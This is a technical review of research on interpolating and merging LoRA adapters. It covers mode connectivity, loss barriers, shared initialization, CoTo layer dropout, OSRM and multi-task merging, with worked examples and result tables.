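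In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (May 2026), Dold, Sommer and colleagues looked for both straight and curved paths between adapters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on science, common-sense and reading questions, using rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices and the output layer.

For each dataset, three adapters were trained independently and joined by two straight segments, from the first to the second and from the second to the third. This was repeated eight times. On average, the training loss peaked midway along each segment.

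They then tried to bend the path around the peaks with Bézier curves, which are smooth curves that a few control points define. In the simplest case, a segment between two adapters θ₀ and θ₁ has one extra control point C, called a handle:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)C + t²θ₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

The curve starts at θ₀, ends at θ₁ and bends towards the handle C, generally without reaching it. At t = ½, the weights on θ₀, C and θ₁ are ¼, ½ and ¼. C is initialised like a new, untrained adapter. Each training step picks a random t, measures the model's loss at that point on a few examples, and adjusts C to reduce it. Neighbouring segments share an endpoint but have separate handles, so the path can change direction abruptly at each adapter.

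When Dold and colleagues held the three trained adapters fixed, the curves lowered the peaks but did not remove them. When they instead trained all the control points together, including the endpoints, the training loss was nearly flat along the whole curve.

The nearly flat curve shows that long, connected paths of good rank-8 adapters exist. It provides little evidence about independently trained adapters, because its endpoints were not independent. The fixed-endpoint curves are the relevant test, but they still have loss peaks, so they support a more modest conclusion than the paper's claim that such curves connect independent adapters through low-loss valleys. More flexible curves might remove these peaks.

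Dold and colleagues also used the paths to make predictions, by averaging the predicted probabilities of models at evenly spaced points. The curves in this comparison have two handles per segment. The table averages their results over five test sets. A lower calibration error is better:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 87.2% | 5.8% |
| Straight segments, three adapters | 87.4% | 4.3% |
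| Ensemble of three adapters | 88.1% | 4.2% |
| Curve through three fixed adapters | 88.4% | 4.2% |
| Curve with all points trained, three endpoints | 88.3% | 4.6% |
| Ensemble of nine adapters | 88.6% | 3.7% |
| Curve through nine fixed adapters | 88.8% | 3.1% |
| Curve with all points trained, nine endpoints | 88.5% | 3.4% |

The curves are about as accurate as the ensembles. Their leads of 0.2 or 0.3 points are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and the curves use far more models. Under the paper's rule for spacing the points, a curve through three adapters averages 13 models and a curve through nine averages 49.

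The same rule gives five models for the straight segments: the three adapters and the two midpoints. Adding the midpoints to the ensemble of three therefore lowers its accuracy from 88.1% to 87.4%. The midpoints are probably less accurate than the adapters, but the small drop does not show how inaccurate they are, because the three adapters can outvote them.

Low training loss along a curve did not reliably lead to better test results. On BoolQ, which the table leaves out, the fully trained curve with nine endpoints scored 87.6%, compared with 89.2% for a single adapter and 89.7% for the ensemble of nine. The peaks on the straight segments also differed on test data, and the difference varied between datasets. The valleys in training loss therefore may not extend to new questions.

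All these paths interpolate A and B separately, so the study doesn't show whether product averaging meets a barrier. The peaks could come from a ridge between the two models or from the cross terms and shrinkage that factor averaging causes. The product average generally isn't on any of the curves either, because every model on them has an update of rank at most 8, while the product average of two independent rank-8 adapters generally has rank 16. The peaks are therefore compatible with the 2025 workshop report of linear mode connectivity for product averages.

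### Why pretraining and low rank might keep adapters together

Neyshabur's fine-tuned image classifiers shared a basin in the straight-line sense because they started from the same pretrained network, and two adapters for the same base also share a starting point. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random changes to the weights of large language models. They found a wide region around each model where performance hardly changed, and outside it performance collapsed. The region was wider for larger models. They argue that pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities, and that fine-tuning should preserve those abilities if it stays inside the basin.

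However, a region that is wide in random directions may be narrow in the direction that separates two adapters. In a space of seven billion dimensions, a random change of length 1 typically moves the model only about 1/84,000 along any given direction, so it would rarely reveal a few steep directions. Chen and colleagues found that the loss rises sharply in the worst directions, and that fine-tuning meant to do harm moves the model almost along them. A basin for basic abilities also need not be a basin for a new task, because the pretrained model lies inside it but may do badly on the task the adapters have learned.

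*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) credits low rank with keeping loss barriers below 0.35 even after heavy overtraining. Low rank might help by restricting the directions in which an adapter can change the model, but it doesn't restrict the size of the change. Multiplying the adapter matrix B by 100 makes the update 100 times larger without changing its rank, so even a rank-1 adapter doesn't limit how far training can move the model.

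The size of the training steps may matter more. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) trained every weight of CLIP on very few examples. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the models stayed close to the pretrained one. On three datasets with one training image per class, the straight lines between runs with different seeds had long stretches of low loss, as did the lines from those runs to the pretrained model.

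Adam, the optimizer most people use for LoRA, did much worse than SGD at first. Its first step changed the weights 82 to 213 times as much as SGD's. Lowering Adam's learning rate until its first step matched SGD's in size raised its average accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. Fine-tuning can therefore stay near the pretrained model without a limit on rank if the steps are small enough. However, these were short runs on tiny datasets, and an adapter trained for thousands of steps could move farther away.

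Dold and colleagues' results also hint that separate adapters may not be very different. They compared their curves with BLoB, a method that explores only the area around a single adapter. BLoB averaged 88.1% on the same five test sets, and its calibration error of 3.7% was as good as that of nine separate adapters. If independent training usually led to basins with very different behaviour, the nine adapters would probably have a clearer advantage.

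### Fine-tuned models that fall into separate groups

The best-known evidence against a single basin comes from Juneja and colleagues, who studied 100 copies of BERT that another group had fine-tuned on the MNLI sentence-inference dataset. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the random initialization of their output layers.

Juneja and colleagues used a diagnostic test called HANS to see how each copy had learned the task. One part contains pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor thanked the nurse" does not imply "the nurse thanked the doctor". A model that only checks for shared words gets such pairs wrong.

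They interpolated between every pair of models and measured the loss on MNLI at steps of 0.1. They then grouped the models by convexity gap, the largest line-based barrier between any two points on the line. The convexity gap can reveal bumps that the barrier between the endpoints misses. For example, if the loss at equal intervals along a line is 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0, the barrier between the endpoints is zero, but the barrier between the two dips is 0.4.

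The models fell into a group of 88 and a group of 12. Lines within a group mostly had low loss, while lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier:

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS accuracy on pairs with shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group relied much more on shared words, although even the larger group got most of these pairs wrong. The groups differed by half a point on MNLI, which amounts to 2.5 standard deviations because scores within each group varied so little. The models in the smaller group may therefore be slightly worse as well as using a different strategy. Juneja and colleagues discuss this possibility but consider strategy the better explanation for MNLI.

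The pattern was weaker on two other tasks. Models that judged whether two questions were duplicates also formed groups, but the groups' F1 scores on the diagnostic test were close, at 43.6 and 42.4. Of 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, only one stood apart from the rest.

The MNLI models also show that models can share a basin in one of the three senses but not another. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the groups with nearly constant loss, so the groups share a basin in the curved-path sense but not in the straight-line sense. In planes through three models from the same group, they found a small rise in loss in the middle, so even models in the same group may not fully share a basin in the whole-region sense. They also looked for a reordering of the neurons that would bring the groups together but found none.

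Training may be unable to follow a low-loss path between two groups. On the duplicate-question task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but models near the centre of either group moved further into it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that "entropic" barriers could cause this. Along a path with such a barrier, the loss stays low but its curvature changes in a way that keeps training in one region. When copies of an image classifier split late enough in training, the curvature varied more than the loss along the line between them.

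Part of the separation in BERT probably comes from the new output layer. When Juneja and colleagues trained that layer alone first and then the whole network, the gaps became much smaller and the clear groups disappeared. Many adapters for text-generating models avoid this source of difference because they keep the base model's output layer, but adapters for classifiers often replace it.

### Later tests of the BERT result

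Two studies from 2023 re-examined the same 100 models. One, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether models in flatter parts of the loss surface did better on HANS, and found that no measure of sharpness predicted the scores. Juneja and colleagues had found the same with one such measure.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) examines which layers make the two groups different. It treats grouping the models by HANS score as essentially the same as grouping them by connectivity, which overstates the match a little. The larger group's HANS scores had a mean of 30.1% and a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of its members probably scored below the best model in the smaller group, which scored about 16%. Neither study trained new models to see whether the groups would appear again.

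In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed the weights of one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Any loss barrier between the trained copies therefore came from that small change. Ordinary training runs also differ in data order, so their barriers should be at least as large.

Kwok and colleagues found barriers when they fine-tuned a newer set of BERT models on language tasks and OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with one billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Earlier and larger changes produced higher barriers. In the two BERT tasks they checked, pairs with higher barriers also had less similar internal features, which suggests that the models had learned different functions. They confirm that barriers can arise between models that share a pretrained start, but they did not test for distinct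 strategies, so they do not establish that the models form groups like those on MNLI.

Kwok and colleagues also found that longer pretraining does not always lower barriers. On two of the BERT tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint produced the highest barriers, and later OLMo checkpoints also led to higher barriers. They suspect that a model can overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. Small image classifiers showed the opposite pattern, with barriers close to zero after full pretraining unless the change to the weights was large.

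Juneja and colleagues report that the barriers between fine-tuned RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models. This counts against a popular explanation of the BERT result, which is that BERT had too little pretraining. The forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that models trained closer to convergence, such as RoBERTa and T5, produce fine-tuned versions that are linearly connected. Its main evidence is that Juneja and colleagues saw no clear groups among the RoBERTa models. Longer pretraining may have removed the sharp division into groups without removing the barriers.

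All of these language-model experiments trained every weight. They make a barrier between adapted models plausible even on the product path, but the barrier might be lower for adapters, which leave W₀ unchanged and often make smaller updates. Distance alone doesn't reliably predict the barrier. The two had little or no relation in BERT, though the relation was clearer in OLMo.

### Solutions from different optimizers

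Two people who train adapters for the same base model may also use different optimizers, which can favour different solutions even on the same data. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimizer that acts on whole weight matrices. Both use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. If training converges, AdamW's weight decay limits the largest entry of each matrix, while Muon's limits the largest singular value.

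These limits can allow different matrices. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones and the 4 × 4 identity matrix both have a largest entry of 1, so either both satisfy AdamW's limit or neither does. But their largest singular values are 4 and 1, so Muon's limit can exclude the matrix of ones and allow the identity.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this difference can put the two optimizers' solutions in regions that no zero-loss path connects, even a curved one. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons that each output zero when their input is negative. The data come in pairs, x and −x. Each neuron can respond to only one member of a pair, and every target is nonzero, so the two neurons must split each pair between them.

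If training with AdamW and Muon divides x and −x between the two neurons differently, any path between the solutions must switch a neuron from responding to x to responding to −x. At some point on the path, that neuron responds to neither input. The other neuron can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs zero on the remaining input, whose target is not zero. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, the squared-error loss (with the usual factor of ½) therefore reaches at least ½ somewhere on any such path.

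The proof needs a very narrow network, specially chosen data and suitable weight-decay settings. In a wide enough network of the same kind, all zero-loss solutions form one connected set. Each optimizer's solutions also form a connected set, and whether the AdamW and Muon sets touch depends on the data and the weight-decay strength.

Experiments on small GPT-2 language models, trained from scratch, gave similar results. Even after Zhang and colleagues aligned pairs trained with the same optimizer, the straight lines between them had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding a single trained bend reduced these to between 0.01 and 0.06. On a bent path between an AdamW model and a Muon model, the loss was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and at most 3.55 at the reported points.

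These models had no pretrained weights in common, so the loss barriers on the straight lines between them are weak evidence about adapters, which share W₀. Training two adapters with different optimizers could still make them harder to average. A fair test would train all the adapters on the same data and compare product averages of AdamW–Muon pairs with those of same-optimizer pairs.

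## Training adapters so that they can be interpolated

People who expect to merge their adapters can prepare for it during training. They can start every adapter from the same factors, train each layer's update to work without the other layers' updates, or choose A so that an adapter responds only weakly to inputs from other tasks. The first and third methods require trainers to exchange something beforehand, while the second only requires them to follow the same training procedure.

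### Starting from the same factors

Averaging the adapters' factors differs from averaging their products by a term that contains A₁ − A₂, so the two give nearly the same result when the adapters' A matrices are nearly equal. The easiest way to arrange this is to give every adapter the same random A. Trainers can share the file containing A or agree on a random seed, as long as they also use the same rank and target layers.

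A shared initialization has a lasting effect because training usually moves A very little. A's gradient is proportional to B, which starts at zero, so A cannot move until B does, and its gradient is still small while B is small. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, after t steps B has changed by order ηt and A by order (ηt)², which is much smaller when ηt is small. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) gives a lemma to this effect and describes A as "almost frozen". Adam enlarges small gradients, so it can move A further than this argument suggests.

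Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained adapters for LLaMA-2-7B on classification and summarization. Adapters that started from the same A ended with very similar A's even when their tasks differed, while adapters that started from different A's ended with A's that had little in common even when the task was the same. Most of the similarity across tasks that earlier papers had attributed to shared knowledge therefore apparently came from the shared starting point. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) swapped the usual initialization, putting zeros in A and random numbers in B, and the pattern of similarity reversed too.

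The possible starts compare as follows:

| How the adapters start | Difference between final A's | Does factor averaging match product averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Different random A's, trained or frozen | large | no |
| Same random A, trained | usually small | approximately |
| Same random A, frozen | zero | exactly |
| Same pretrained adapter, both factors trained | depends on how far training moves them | approximately, after short training |

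A rank-one example shows how much a shared A can help. Suppose two adapters have B's of equal size in perpendicular directions. If their A's are also equal in size and perpendicular, the correction at the midpoint is 71% as large as the product average. If the difference between the A's is instead 5% of their size, the correction is 2.5% as large as the product average.

The correction is exactly zero only if A stays fixed. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) found that clients' trained A's were similar but not identical, and had moved from their starting values. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, therefore froze one random A for all clients. This makes the factor and product paths identical, but the loss can still rise along that path.

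Freezing A without sharing it does not help factor averaging. *LoRI* (2025) gives each task its own frozen random A, so that the adapters' updates are nearly orthogonal, and finds that concatenation merges them better than factor averaging does. (How much orthogonality helps is in dispute. Zhang and colleagues found that it played a limited role.)

Sharing a trainable random A should not reduce single-task accuracy, since one random draw is as good as another. Freezing A is riskier because it confines the adapter to its r starting directions. *SEQR* (2025) cites several papers in which a frozen or shared A did as well as ordinary training or better, but the choice of A still matters. In *LoRA-FA* (2023), Llama-3-8B at rank 128 scored 75.6 on school mathematics problems with a frozen Gaussian A, and 70.2 with a frozen A built from the main directions of the pretrained weights. A random A captures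 some of almost any gradient, whereas the A built from the pretrained weights misses any gradient that lies entirely outside the chosen directions.

*FedEx-LoRA* (2024) keeps both factors trainable and still gets an exact average of the clients' updates. The server averages each factor separately, subtracts the product of those averages from the average of the clients' products, and adds the difference to the frozen base weights. Every client must then switch to the new base, which a federated server can arrange but unrelated trainers usually can't.

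### A pretrained adapter as the start

In *Seeded LoRA*, Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues (2024) started every adapter from the same partly trained generic adapter. They report that the resulting fine-tuned adapters were linearly mode connected. They merged them using an untrained router that gave each adapter equal weight. Across 16 tasks, tested without worked examples, the result beat ordinary LoRA and a mixture of LoRA adapters by an average of 7 percentage points.

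If this router averages the adapters' outputs in each layer, it computes the product average, so the gain cannot come from removing cross terms. Part of it may come from the generic adapter itself. If that adapter's update is U and training for task i adds Dᵢ, the average of N adapters is

U + (D₁ + … + D_N)/N.

Averaging leaves the generic update at full strength and dilutes only what each task adds. The 7-point gain may come from the common start, from this extra training, or from both.

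Factor averaging from a pretrained start is only approximate. The correction could even be larger than with a common random A, because B is no longer zero and A can learn from the first step. (*SeedLoRA* (2025), despite its name, is a different method, which merges adapters trained for one task from different seeds.)

A shared start could also make averaging less useful, because similar adapters have fewer independent errors to cancel. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026) tested averaging with Whisper, a speech recognition model, on Arabic speech that switches between languages. Averaging the products of two checkpoints from one run gave an error rate of 19.28%. Averaging two runs with different seeds gave 16.91%, compared with 18.71% for the better run alone. Two checkpoints from one run share far more than their starting A, so sharing only that A would probably reduce the benefit of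 averaging by less than these results suggest. But product averaging doesn't need a common A, and different starts may help when the adapters are trained on the same task.

None of these shared starts can help adapters that already exist, unless they happen to have one.

### Switching layers off at random

CoTo lets trainers use different random starts. Its authors call all the LoRA factors in one layer an adapter, and at each training step they switch some of these layer adapters off at random. For T training steps, step t works as follows:

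1. Compute the probability p = min(1, 4t/3T).
2. For each layer, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and switch the layer's adapter on if the number is at most p.
3. Run the model, using only the pretrained weights in layers whose adapters are off.
4. Compute the loss and update the adapters that are on.

In a model with 12 layers and 1,000 training steps, on average about one layer's adapter is active at step 75 and six are active at step 375. From step 750, all 12 are active and training proceeds as in ordinary LoRA. Each layer's adapter is active for about 62.5% of the steps. Skipping inactive adapters cut training time from 7 hours 38 minutes to 7 hours 5 minutes for ordinary LoRA, and by about 24% for two slower variants of LoRA.

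CopRA, the 2024 precursor, used the same schedule. Zhuang and colleagues based it on a finding by Adilova and colleagues that averaging two networks in only one layer causes hardly any barrier. They expect that early in training, when few layer adapters are on, separate runs will find solutions that can be averaged layer by layer, and that later training will stay close to those solutions.

### What the CoTo theorem proves

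Zhuang and colleagues support CoTo with a theorem about models in which only some layer adapters are on. Let L be the number of layers and ỹⱼ the average prediction over all ways of switching on exactly j of them. For a fixed p and a convex loss ℓ, the theorem states that

min E[ℓ(ŷ, y)] ≥ min Σⱼ wⱼ(p) ℓ(ỹⱼ, y).

Here ŷ is the prediction when a random set of adapters is on, y is the correct answer, and both minimums are over the adapters' updates. The weight wⱼ(p) = (L choose j)pʲ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ʲ is the probability that exactly j adapters are on.

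The proof groups the random sets by size and applies Jensen's inequality to each group. By this inequality, when the loss is convex, the average loss of several predictions is at least the loss of their average. For example, suppose the correct answer is 1, and switching on one of two layers gives a prediction of 0, while switching on the other gives 2. Each prediction has a squared error of 1, but their average is 1, which has an error of 0.

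The theorem concerns one set of adapters, with no second model or path between models, so it does not bound a loss barrier. For example, negating both factors of an adapter leaves every quantity in the theorem unchanged, but averaging the original and negated factors at λ = 0.5 gives the untuned model, whose loss may be very high.

The proposed link between CoTo and linear mode connectivity is dropout stability, which means that a model still works after some of its parts are removed. CoTo's training objective gives a more direct reason to expect this stability than the theorem does. It averages the losses of models with only some adapters active, so it can be low only if most of the likely ones do well. Nothing enforces this in the last quarter of training, but the stability seems to last. On the texture task, CoTo's adapters kept much more of their accuracy than ordinary ones when Zhuang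 and colleagues removed the adapters from every other layer or from a block of four layers.

The evidence that dropout stability implies a straight low-loss path is weaker. Zhuang and colleagues say earlier work shows that it often does, citing Frankle's group and Adilova's. But Frankle's group tested stability to the order and augmentation of training examples, not to missing layers.

Dropout stability might still help. If each layer's update contributed to the output in proportion to its size and regardless of the other layers, the product average would match an ensemble of the two models' outputs, which has no line-based barrier. Layers that learn to work without each other may come closer to this ideal. However, this argument applies to product averaging, and in the multi-task comparison CoTo greatly improved factor averaging but not product averaging. Some of its benefit for factor averaging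 therefore probably has another cause.

### Layer contributions, ablations and accuracy

Zhuang and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, to measure how much each layer's adapter contributes. A layer's value is the improvement from switching on its adapter, averaged over many combinations of the other adapters. With ordinary LoRA on the texture task, the top 4 of 12 layers accounted for 69% of the total, compared with 33% if all layers had contributed equally. The contributions were much more even with CoTo, and more even still at a checkpoint a quarter of the way through training.

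Most of the ablations measure the accuracy of single models on mathematics problems. Random switching for the first 75% of training gave a good balance between accuracy and training time. Switching adapters off at random, or starting with those in the higher layers, worked better than starting with those in the lower layers. In a separate test on textures, an exponential schedule improved merging but slowed early learning, while a sine-shaped schedule sped up learning but made the adapters less robust. The linear schedule is therefore a compromise, and someone who cares mainly about merging might do better with the exponential one.

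CoTo seems to lower single-task accuracy only slightly, if at all. It raised average accuracy on the 11 image datasets by about half a point. On six text-classification tasks, the average fell from 90.5% to 89.6% at one learning rate and did not change at another.

On mathematics problems, CoTo raised ordinary LoRA from 42.1% to 55.9%, but it used a learning rate five times the default, and the baseline came from another paper. A test with LoRA-Pro, a variant of LoRA, shows how much the learning rate matters:

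| Learning rate | LoRA-Pro | LoRA-Pro with CoTo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 55.70% | 55.83% |
| 0.0001 | 55.85% | 57.16% |
| 0.0002 | 40.91% | 56.25% |

When each method uses its best rate from this table, the gain is only about 1.3 points. CoTo's clearer advantage is that it still works at a rate that ruins ordinary training. (The paper gives the same score and standard deviation for LoRA-Pro at 0.0001 as for ordinary LoRA with CoTo, so one of them may be a copying error.)

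CoTo cannot improve a finished adapter without retraining it. The reported merges are also only between CoTo adapters, so it isn't clear how well a CoTo adapter would merge with an ordinary one.

### Distances between trained adapters

Since CoTo raised accuracy at the midpoint between two seeds from 39% to 79%, one might guess that it leads different runs to the same solution, but the distances between adapters suggest otherwise. Zhuang and colleagues measured them on the texture task, where independent random starts were 1.155 apart and nearly identical ones 0.02 apart:

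| Distance | Training | Rate 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From start to finish | Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| From start to finish | CoTo | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| Between finished adapters, independent starts | Ordinary | 1.70 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Between finished adapters, independent starts | CoTo | 1.38 | 1.53 | 2.14 | 2.63 |
| Between finished adapters, nearly identical starts | Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
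| Between finished adapters, nearly identical starts | CoTo | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

CoTo adapters trained from independent starts finish 9% to 19% closer together than ordinary ones, but still further apart than they began. If two runs started 1.155 apart and each moved a distance m in unrelated directions, they would finish about √(1.155² + 2m²) apart. For CoTo, this formula gives 1.44, 1.61, 2.11 and 2.59 at the four learning rates, close to the measured distances. There is therefore no sign that CoTo's runs move towards a common solution. Ordinary runs finish further apart than they would if they moved in unrelated directions, which is hard to explain.

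The starting point matters much more than the choice between CoTo and ordinary training. At a learning rate of 0.0001, two ordinary adapters with nearly identical starts finish 0.07 apart. Unrelated movements of the same length would leave them about 0.64 apart, so they must have moved almost in parallel. At a learning rate of 0.001, ordinary adapters mostly lose this agreement, while CoTo's adapters still finish only 0.52 apart. Combining CoTo with a shared A could therefore help at high learning rates, but Zhuang and colleagues do not report how well the adapters with nearly identical starts merge.

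The distance between adapters' weights is also a poor guide to how differently they behave. The CopRA paper noted that its adapters from different seeds merged better than ordinary ones, although they were not necessarily more similar to each other. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 adapters trained from different seeds to predict brain activity. Their updates were orthogonal because each update responds only to the input directions in its own A matrix, yet the adapters computed nearly the same function. Pairing an adapter with the output layer from another seed's run reduced performance by no more than the normal variation between seeds. The paper recommends comparing adapters by their activations instead of their weights.

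### Avoiding the inputs of other tasks

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, choose each adapter's starting A to limit its effect on other tasks. Their method, OSRM, is meant for merges that add the adapters' products. If a layer receives an input h₁ from task 1, a model with both updates at full strength computes

(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁.

The last term is the unwanted effect of the second adapter. It would vanish if A₂h₁ were zero, but real inputs vary in every direction, so no useful A₂ can ignore them all. OSRM makes the response as small as possible instead. With k sample inputs from task 1 as the rows of a matrix H₁, it solves

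minimize ‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖² subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I.

The constraint makes the rows of A₂ perpendicular and of length one, which rules out the trivial answer A₂ = 0. The quantity to minimize equals (k − 1) times the trace of A₂SA₂ᵀ, where S = H₁ᵀH₁/(k − 1). Its minimum comes from taking the r eigenvectors of S with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions where task 1's inputs are weakest. The unwanted effect is then limited, because

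‖B₂A₂H₁ᵀ‖ ≤ ‖B₂‖ × ‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖,

where ‖B₂‖ is the largest singular value of B₂.

This limit is only useful if B₂ stays small. Suppose task 1's inputs have typical sizes of 3, 1 and 0.1 along three perpendicular directions. A rank-one adapter that reads only the third direction responds with a typical size of 0.1, compared with about 1.8 for a random direction. If task 2's inputs have a typical size of 1 along the third direction, the adapter can learn from them easily. But if task 2's inputs also have a typical size of 0.1 in that direction, B₂ has to be ten times larger to have the same effect on task 2, which makes its effect on task 1 ten times larger too. OSRM therefore depends on the tasks having different inputs, and it doesn't offer this protection between two adapters for the same task.

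For more than two tasks, OSRM combines the inputs of all the other tasks when choosing each A. Trainers must therefore know in advance which tasks they will merge, and must share some information about the inputs. In the main experiments, Zhang and Zhou average 100 samples from each task, which saves memory and reveals less about the data. Taken literally, their formula then gives each A only seven vectors to avoid when merging eight tasks. RoBERTa-large has 1,024 dimensions per layer, so many choices of A avoid all seven completely, and they all score equally well on the objective. Comparing OSRM with other A's that meet the same condition would show whether its particular choice matters.

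Freezing A at the OSRM solution significantly reduced single-task accuracy, so Zhang and Zhou use it only as a starting point. Training then changes A by at most about 14%, which they consider marginal. The change could still matter if it moves A towards a direction where the other task's inputs are strong. In the three-direction example, a 14% move towards the first direction would raise the typical response from 0.1 to about 0.43.

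Zhang and Zhou tested OSRM on eight language-understanding tasks with rank-8 adapters. The table gives average scores for single adapters and for task arithmetic, which here multiplies the sum of the eight updates by 0.3. The merged update is therefore 2.4 times the product average.

| Base model | Single, ordinary | Single, OSRM | Merged, ordinary | Merged, OSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 88.05 | 87.87 | 70.04 | 76.59 |
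| T5-large | 86.38 | 87.01 | 52.96 | 55.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.42 | 85.52 | 65.68 | 68.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.54 | 88.33 | 73.22 | 74.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.94 | 88.77 | 63.28 | 72.75 |

OSRM barely reduces single-task performance and improves the merged model in every row. Across all the merging methods tested, it raised the average in 19 of 21 comparisons. Results varied considerably between tasks. For Llama-3-8B with task arithmetic, four tasks improved, one did not change and three got worse. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 10.0 to 52.9.

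With 5,000 samples per task instead of 100, two of the three merging methods tested did worse than without OSRM, although in theory more samples should represent the other tasks' inputs better. Zhang and Zhou suggest that larger samples overlap more with the adapter's own task, so avoiding them discards useful knowledge. In a separate test that varied the number of tasks, OSRM had no clear advantage with five or fewer, which makes it less promising for interpolating between two adapters.

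Zhang and Zhou also tried applying OSRM after training, by replacing each update ΔW with ΔWAᵀA, the closest update that acts only on input directions in the chosen A. This discards everything the adapter learned for other directions. For RoBERTa-large, the average score of single adapters fell from 88.05 to 35.07, and every merged model scored about 35. The merged models therefore only match the damaged single adapters, although Zhang and Zhou describe merged performance as largely preserved. Ordinary adapters merged with task arithmetic score 70.04, so applying OSRM after training is far worse than leaving the adapters unchanged.

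## Merging adapters trained on different tasks

When two adapters were trained on the same task, a flat interpolation curve on that task shows that their average works. A model merged from adapters trained on different tasks has to do well on all of them, and a flat curve on one task is no evidence of how it performs on the others.

### Low loss on every task at once

Let Lᵢ be the loss on task i and θᵢ the model with that task's own adapter. A merged model θ succeeds if

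Lᵢ(θ) ≤ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + ε for every task i,

where ε is the largest rise in loss the user will accept. Adding up the losses is a much weaker test. Suppose a model has one weight, x, which starts at 0. Task 1 has the loss (x − 1)² and task 2 has the loss (x + 1)², so training moves x to 1 for the first task and to −1 for the second:

| Model | x | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
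| Adapter 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adapter 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The summed loss has no barrier, and at the midpoint it is half its value at the endpoints. But the midpoint is the untuned model, so it has lost everything that both adapters learned. The two tasks require opposite changes to the same weight, so no merging method can satisfy both.

The average can also fail when the tasks don't conflict. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both initially 0, and the two tasks have losses (x − 1)² and (y − 1)². The adapters end at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.25 on each task, while their sum, (1, 1), has zero loss on both. With n such tasks, the average keeps 1/n of each update and has a loss of (1 − 1/n)² on each task. For eight tasks, that is 0.77, compared with 1 for the untuned model.

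Real updates probably overlap in part. If two updates share a component c and each have their own component, p₁ and p₂, their sum is 2c + p₁ + p₂ and their average is c + ½p₁ + ½p₂. The sum doubles the shared part and the average halves the rest, so no single scale keeps both at their original size.

Interference is the loss of one adapter's learned behaviour caused by adding another adapter's update. To separate it from this dilution, one can run the first adapter alone at the strength it has in the merge, then add the others. The first step measures dilution and the second measures interference. Most benchmark tables give only the final merged score, which combines the two.

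### What cross-task linearity predicts

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, proposed a reason to expect such merges to work. They define linear mode connectivity as requiring both models to have about the same loss, which rules out most pairs trained on different tasks. But they found that the models' internal features often still combine linearly. If f⁽ˡ⁾(θ) is the output of layer l, cross-task linearity means that

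f⁽ˡ⁾(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≈ λf⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + (1 − λ)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂)

at every layer and for every λ between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues checked both the direction and the length of the features, using examples from both tasks. The approximation held well for small networks trained on rotated digits and on separate groups of image classes, and they report the same for larger fine-tuned image and text models.

If the approximation were exact at the output, a merged model would behave like an ensemble that averages logits, and neither task would have a line-based barrier. The merged model could still perform poorly. For example, if adapter 1 has a loss of 0.2 on its own task and adapter 2 has a loss of 2.6 on that same task, linearity only guarantees that the midpoint's loss is at most 1.4.

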